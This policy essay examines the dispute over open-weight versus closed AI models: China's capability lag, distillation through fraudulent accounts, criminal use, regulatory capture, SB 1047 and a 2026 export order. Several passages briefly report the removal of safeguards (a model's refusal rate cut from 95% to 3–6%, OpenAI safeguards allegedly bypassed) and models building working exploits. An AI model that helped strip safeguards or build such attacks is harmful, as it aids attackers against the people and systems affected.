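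The gap also depends on the task. K3 ranked third on a general index, but in the joint test it did much worse at hacking. The testers gave each model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models turned an average of 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, and K3 managed none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the test compared what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them.

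Chinese models seem to be about half a year behind the closed frontier in hacking. UK AISI put GLM-5.2, which came out in June and did worse than K3 in the joint test, 4 to 7 months behind. It had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for the later GLM-5.3. The chairmen of the two House committees nevertheless wrote that Chinese models no longer remain "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's report in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic that was five months older. If Zhipu's model was GLM-5.3, as seems likely, this five-month lag is only a month or two shorter than Barry's estimate. The chairmen's evidence therefore points to a lag of slightly less than six months.

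### Distillation from closed models

The committees' third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". To distil a closed model in secret, a company opens many accounts under false names, often through intermediaries that hide where the requests come from. It asks the model millions of questions, records the answers and trains its own model on them. The company still needs engineers, chips and a reasonably good model to start with, but it avoids much of the work of producing good training examples.

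In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote to federal agencies about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies concluded the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory also listed the models each company had targeted, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* explains. According to CyberScoop, the agencies considered distillation the core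 of the companies' development strategy.

The evidence that Chinese companies collected answers from American models on a large scale is strong, because American developers can see the accounts and the requests. Anthropic, for instance, said in February 2026 that three of the companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The evidence of how much the answers improved the Chinese models is much weaker. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without the answers and comparing the results, which only the Chinese companies can do.

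DeepSeek R1 is the most disputed case. OpenAI told a House panel in 2025 that DeepSeek's employees had got round its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning, and had used its models to grade answers and filter training data. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI believed DeepSeek had probably drawn on open-source models too. The panel concluded that distillation was "highly likely", and Mahmood (2026) of the America First Policy Institute repeated this finding in testimony to Congress. But OpenAI competed with DeepSeek and had an obvious interest in this explanation. When the journal *Nature* reviewed its paper, DeepSeek denied having trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One of the reviewers, Lewis Tunstall of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, could not rule this out but thought DeepSeek probably had not needed such examples, because other laboratories had since got similar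 results with DeepSeek's method.

There is a similar disagreement about K3. Interconnects attributes the model to competent scaling of known ingredients, including data, algorithms and training environments, which would make distillation a fairly small factor. The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking results. That would make sense if American models had refused to answer questions about building attacks, leaving Moonshot with few good examples to copy. But Moonshot may have put less effort into hacking, and the test results fit either explanation.

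The committees themselves describe other causes of China's progress. They found that Chinese developers absorb heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. They also cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling companies earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. These sales involve neither open weights nor stolen answers. With so many causes, it is much safer to say that distillation contributed to the progress than that it accounts for most of it.

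If the committees are right about distillation, China has gained capability from closed American models too, which reduces the advantage of keeping models closed but doesn't eliminate it. This is a problem for Khosla's plan to sell AI abroad while keeping the models at home, because some of the customers would be working for a competitor. But China still gains capability more slowly from closed models than from open ones, and developers of closed models can block suspicious accounts, hide a model's reasoning or limit access to selected partners.

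Chinese officials may be coming round to Khosla's view. The State Council had called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", but the committees noted reports that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models. Some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

### Criminals and other users

An open release can benefit others besides China. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. According to public reports that the House chairmen cite, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

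Safeguards do little to prevent this kind of use. The committees reported that an estimated $4,400 of work could cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3 and 6%. In October Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, for about $1,000 per attack. Defenders also use these models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

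The time gained is different for criminals, because most of them could never train a frontier model and few could steal one. Unless they can misuse a closed model, they have to wait until somebody releases the weights of a good enough model. At present that is usually a Chinese company, so an American laboratory that withholds its weights delays criminals by months.

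## Monopoly and regulatory capture in the record since 2023

Andreessen's case against Khosla was mainly about domestic competition, and he had made it well before March 2024. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published in June 2023, he borrows an idea from economists who studied Prohibition. Baptists wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was harmful, while bootleggers wanted the ban so they could profit from illegal sales. He argues that the Baptists in AI sincerely fear the technology, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit from "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023).

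*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) extends the argument to start-ups in every field. In its account of regulatory capture, a successful company enters politics to keep its position and supports rules that sound like protection for the public. The rules cost newcomers more than they cost the company. Fewer newcomers survive, and the incumbents become a government-backed monopoly or cartel.

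A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a rule required $5 million a year of testing and legal work, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, and a start-up with revenue of $10 million would spend 50%. On the podcast that Fortune reported on in 2023, Andreessen said that big companies wanted a business in which everyone needed "fleets of lawyers". His firm's head of AI policy, who had worked at Meta for eight years, made the same point about compliance costs to Lawfare.

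That reasoning works for a rule that applies to everybody, but is weaker for one that applies only to frontier models, because a start-up able to train such a model has already raised so much money that $5 million hardly matters. Many smaller start-ups build on weights that a larger company gives away, and if that company had to stop, they would have to buy access from a closed developer instead. Khosla's policy could therefore strengthen OpenAI even if no start-up had to do any compliance work.

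Andreessen's main historical example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to prevent another banking crisis. He says the big banks took it over, and points out that they are now much larger. But several of them grew by buying failing rivals in 2008, before the Act, and he does not estimate how large they would be without it.

Andreessen accepts that the fear behind a rule may be justified even if capture is real. He writes that bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right", and that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". A few paragraphs later he questions the Baptists' motives anyway, though he says he wouldn't normally do so. By Andreessen's own standard, Khosla could make money from a restriction on open models and still be right about China.

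### What each man stood to gain

Khosla Ventures bought 5% of OpenAI for $50 million in 2019, according to *OpenAI's original VC bet* (Lazarus, 2026). The deal was twice as large as any first investment Khosla had made in 40 years, and he sent his investors a letter apologizing and admitting that it looked "foolhardy". In March 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that valued it at $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). Later investors have presumably reduced Khosla's share, but at that valuation even 1% would be worth about $8.5 billion. He had a very large financial interest in OpenAI's success, which free models of equal quality would threaten.

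Khosla told Lazarus that he had invested in OpenAI partly because Google and Baidu were ahead and he didn't want Chinese AI to dominate the West. If so, he was worried about China before he owned the shares, and the worry cannot simply be an excuse for protecting them. But he was recalling his motives seven years later, after the investment had made him a great deal of money.

Andreessen has sat on Meta's board since June 2008, and Meta's Llama was the best-known family of American open-weight models when he argued with Khosla. Besides Mistral, his firm has backed Black Forest Labs, which releases the weights of image models, and Replit, a programming company that builds on other companies' models. It also co-led OpenAI's 2026 funding round. The firm therefore profits if open models flourish or if OpenAI dominates, and it has not published enough to show which interest is larger.

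Khosla's investments don't all favor one side of the dispute either. He was an early backer of DoorDash, one of the companies that told Congress how much they relied on Chinese open-weight models. Both men's holdings gave them a motive, and their wealth and position gave them access to officials. But those holdings aren't evidence of whether releasing a model helps China.

### From SB 1047 to the AI Action Plan

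California's SB 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener in February 2024, came closest of that year's bills to what Andreessen feared. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them if the model caused a catastrophe. The bill did not ban open weights, but no developer can shut down copies on other people's computers, and a company might well stop releasing weights if it could be liable for what strangers did with them. Legislators later limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control.

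Khosla and Andreessen both opposed the bill. Andreessen's firm campaigned against it, and when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, Andreessen thanked him for siding with the "freedom to compute". At a conference the next month, Khosla called Wiener clueless about the real dangers of AI, which Khosla saw as threats to national security.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, California state senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after Wiener made some of them, it said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI's and Google's opposition fits poorly with Andreessen's theory that the leading closed companies will welcome safety rules. They may have hoped for a federal law that they could influence more easily, since OpenAI argued that Washington should handle the matter. But if the theory can explain both support for a rule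 and opposition to it, it doesn't help much in predicting how companies will respond.

The federal government was more favourable to open models than Andreessen's accusation implied. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report on open weights that President Biden had ordered. It advised against restricting them for now, and recommended that the government collect evidence of the risks and prepare to act if the risks grew. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models, but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May, before companies had to comply with it.

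Trump's AI Action Plan, which followed in July 2025, left the choice between open and closed release to the developer and directed agencies to create a supportive environment for open models, partly because they could become global standards. In its recommendations for the plan, a16z had asked for rules that let small companies compete with larger ones, so it got much of what it wanted.

Khosla, by his own account, had lobbied for a ban on open-sourcing state-of-the-art models, but neither administration adopted one. Opposition from Andreessen and others may have prevented it. Andreessen's side had money to spend on politics. In August 2025 his firm, which speaks for "Little Tech," was among the founding donors of Leading the Future, a political campaign fund that started with more than $100 million. Another founding donor was Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, the largest closed laboratory.

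On a podcast in 2025, Andreessen said open source had become much safer in American law. He asked listeners to compare a world that ran on American open models with a world, including the United States, that ran on Chinese software. His reason for releasing models was now close to Khosla's reason for withholding them, since both wanted other countries to depend on American AI. Khosla would sell it to them as a service, while Andreessen thought they would take a free Chinese model if America did not offer one.

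### The export-control order of June 2026

When the government did step in forcefully, it acted against closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most powerful models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Officials feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" the models by bypassing their safeguards. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of export controls of its kind. It reported that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

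The department relented in stages, first letting Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Then, in a 30 June letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed an export licence. Anthropic agreed to let the government test future frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity, which it hoped would become the basis of industry-wide rules.

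Anthropic, which had asked for regulation more often than any other laboratory, was the one that lost its products. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics blamed the company's own warnings. The *Financial Times* had found that words about risk, regulation or restrictions made up 5 in every 1,000 words in statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Sam Altman. If Anthropic had intended the warnings to hinder its rivals, the plan backfired.

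The settlement looks more like the process Andreessen described. Four very large companies agreed to write a standard that smaller ones might later have to meet. A shared scale for jailbreaks could be cheap and useful, but a start-up would have good reason to worry that much larger companies were drafting it.

Both investors could also cite the order in support of their positions. Because the models were closed, Anthropic could withdraw them on the day the order came, which is the control Khosla wanted. But customers who had done nothing wrong lost their best model for more than two weeks. A company running an open-weight model on its own computers could have carried on.

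### The open letter of July 2026

The argument returned to open models with the launch of Kimi K3. Within days, the press reported that the Trump administration was again considering a ban on Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies that had stolen American technology. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter in favour of open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) found that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. These included Andreessen Horowitz, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and Hugging Face.

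OpenAI and Google signed the letter over the weekend. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces it and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including DoorDash. Neither Khosla Ventures nor Sequoia Capital, both investors in OpenAI, is on the list, but a missing signature is poor evidence of opposition.

The letter argues that open weights create competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud computing and applications. It concedes that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it holds that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that a few closed models would be "single points of failure". It asks the government to avoid premature restrictions, give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and treat distillation as a normal technique unless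 someone does it unlawfully.

Large companies also gain from open models, which complicates the picture of big firms against small ones. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of AI increases Nvidia's chip sales. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives more examples. Nvidia planned to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, partly to make its hardware the standard. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, wanted to avoid depending on one closed supplier. Meta could undercut its rivals' subscriptions by giving models away, and investors such as a16z needed cheap models for start-ups that could not afford to train their own.

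The same article explained OpenAI's absence as a defence of its commercial position, but OpenAI signed that weekend. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) then suggested that OpenAI had a selfish reason to oppose a ban, since it didn't want the government deciding which models companies may offer. Both explanations are plausible, but if commentators can find a selfish motive for either signing or refusing, the motive doesn't help much in judging the letter. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* called signing "a selfish act" that also served consumers and businesses.

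That left Anthropic as the only frontier laboratory that had not signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a post Anthropic published, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He most feared an authoritarian government having better AI than America's, whether or not the model was open, and wrote that the most dangerous model might be trained in secret for the Chinese military. He also feared misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would prevent neither danger, he wrote, though it would protect American AI companies from competition.

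Amodei also asked the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He thought wide access could easily help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence took years.

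Amodei shares Khosla's fear of China but would respond mainly with controls on chips. His testing proposal could still keep some open models off the market. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can add filters and monitor users. Anyone can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so its developer might have to withhold the weights if it fails. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. This answers the objection about compliance costs but not the one about start-ups that build on a larger company's weights.

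The investor David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation and pharmaceuticals do, but large companies dominate both, so Andreessen could accept Kahn's point and still worry about a cartel.

At the end of July, the White House was finishing a nominally voluntary process for laboratories to submit their most advanced models before release. The framework published in August does not cover open models, so for now closed developers have the extra work, the opposite of what Andreessen predicted.

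### Competition and prices

There is some evidence of concentration, though it varies by market. OpenAI said in March 2026 that ChatGPT received six times as many monthly web visits as the next largest AI app, and that people spent four times as long on it as on all other AI apps combined. OpenAI was raising money and had reason to choose flattering figures, but selective reporting is unlikely to account for so large a lead. OpenAI gained that lead through a popular product and a great deal of capital, without a licensing scheme to keep rivals out.

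Business customers have more choice. Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue by August, according to Kahn's newsletter, while OpenAI had been earning $2 billion a month in March. Khosla told Lazarus that a different company would probably have the best model every six months, and named Google, Anthropic and Meta as credible challengers. Huang said early in the year that open models produced one in every four tokens. That would make them a substantial part of the market, though cheap models earn much less per token than expensive ones.

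Andreessen did not think AI would become a monopoly on its own. In his 2023 essay he predicted that its makers would cut prices out of greed, to reach the largest possible market, as long as the government let them compete. Open models push prices down further because anyone with suitable computers can sell access to them, so no developer can charge much more than they cost to run. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure", which he would welcome given how much every company spends on AI.

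Much of the competitive pressure on closed American laboratories now comes from China. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, a large American open-weight model released in June, scored 47.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 53.9 for Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6. An American ban on Chinese models would therefore remove some of the strongest competition the closed laboratories face, whatever its effect on security. Khosla's original proposal to withhold American frontier weights would help those laboratories less today, because their customers could still turn to Moonshot.

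Khosla still sees a "techno-economic war" with China. But when Kimi K3 appeared, he agreed with Sacks's criticism of American regulation and also criticized immigration policy. Neither complaint concerns open weights. Letting in more foreign engineers might well speed up American research, but it would also make it harder to tighten security at the laboratories, as he demands, because clearances for foreign staff are slow.
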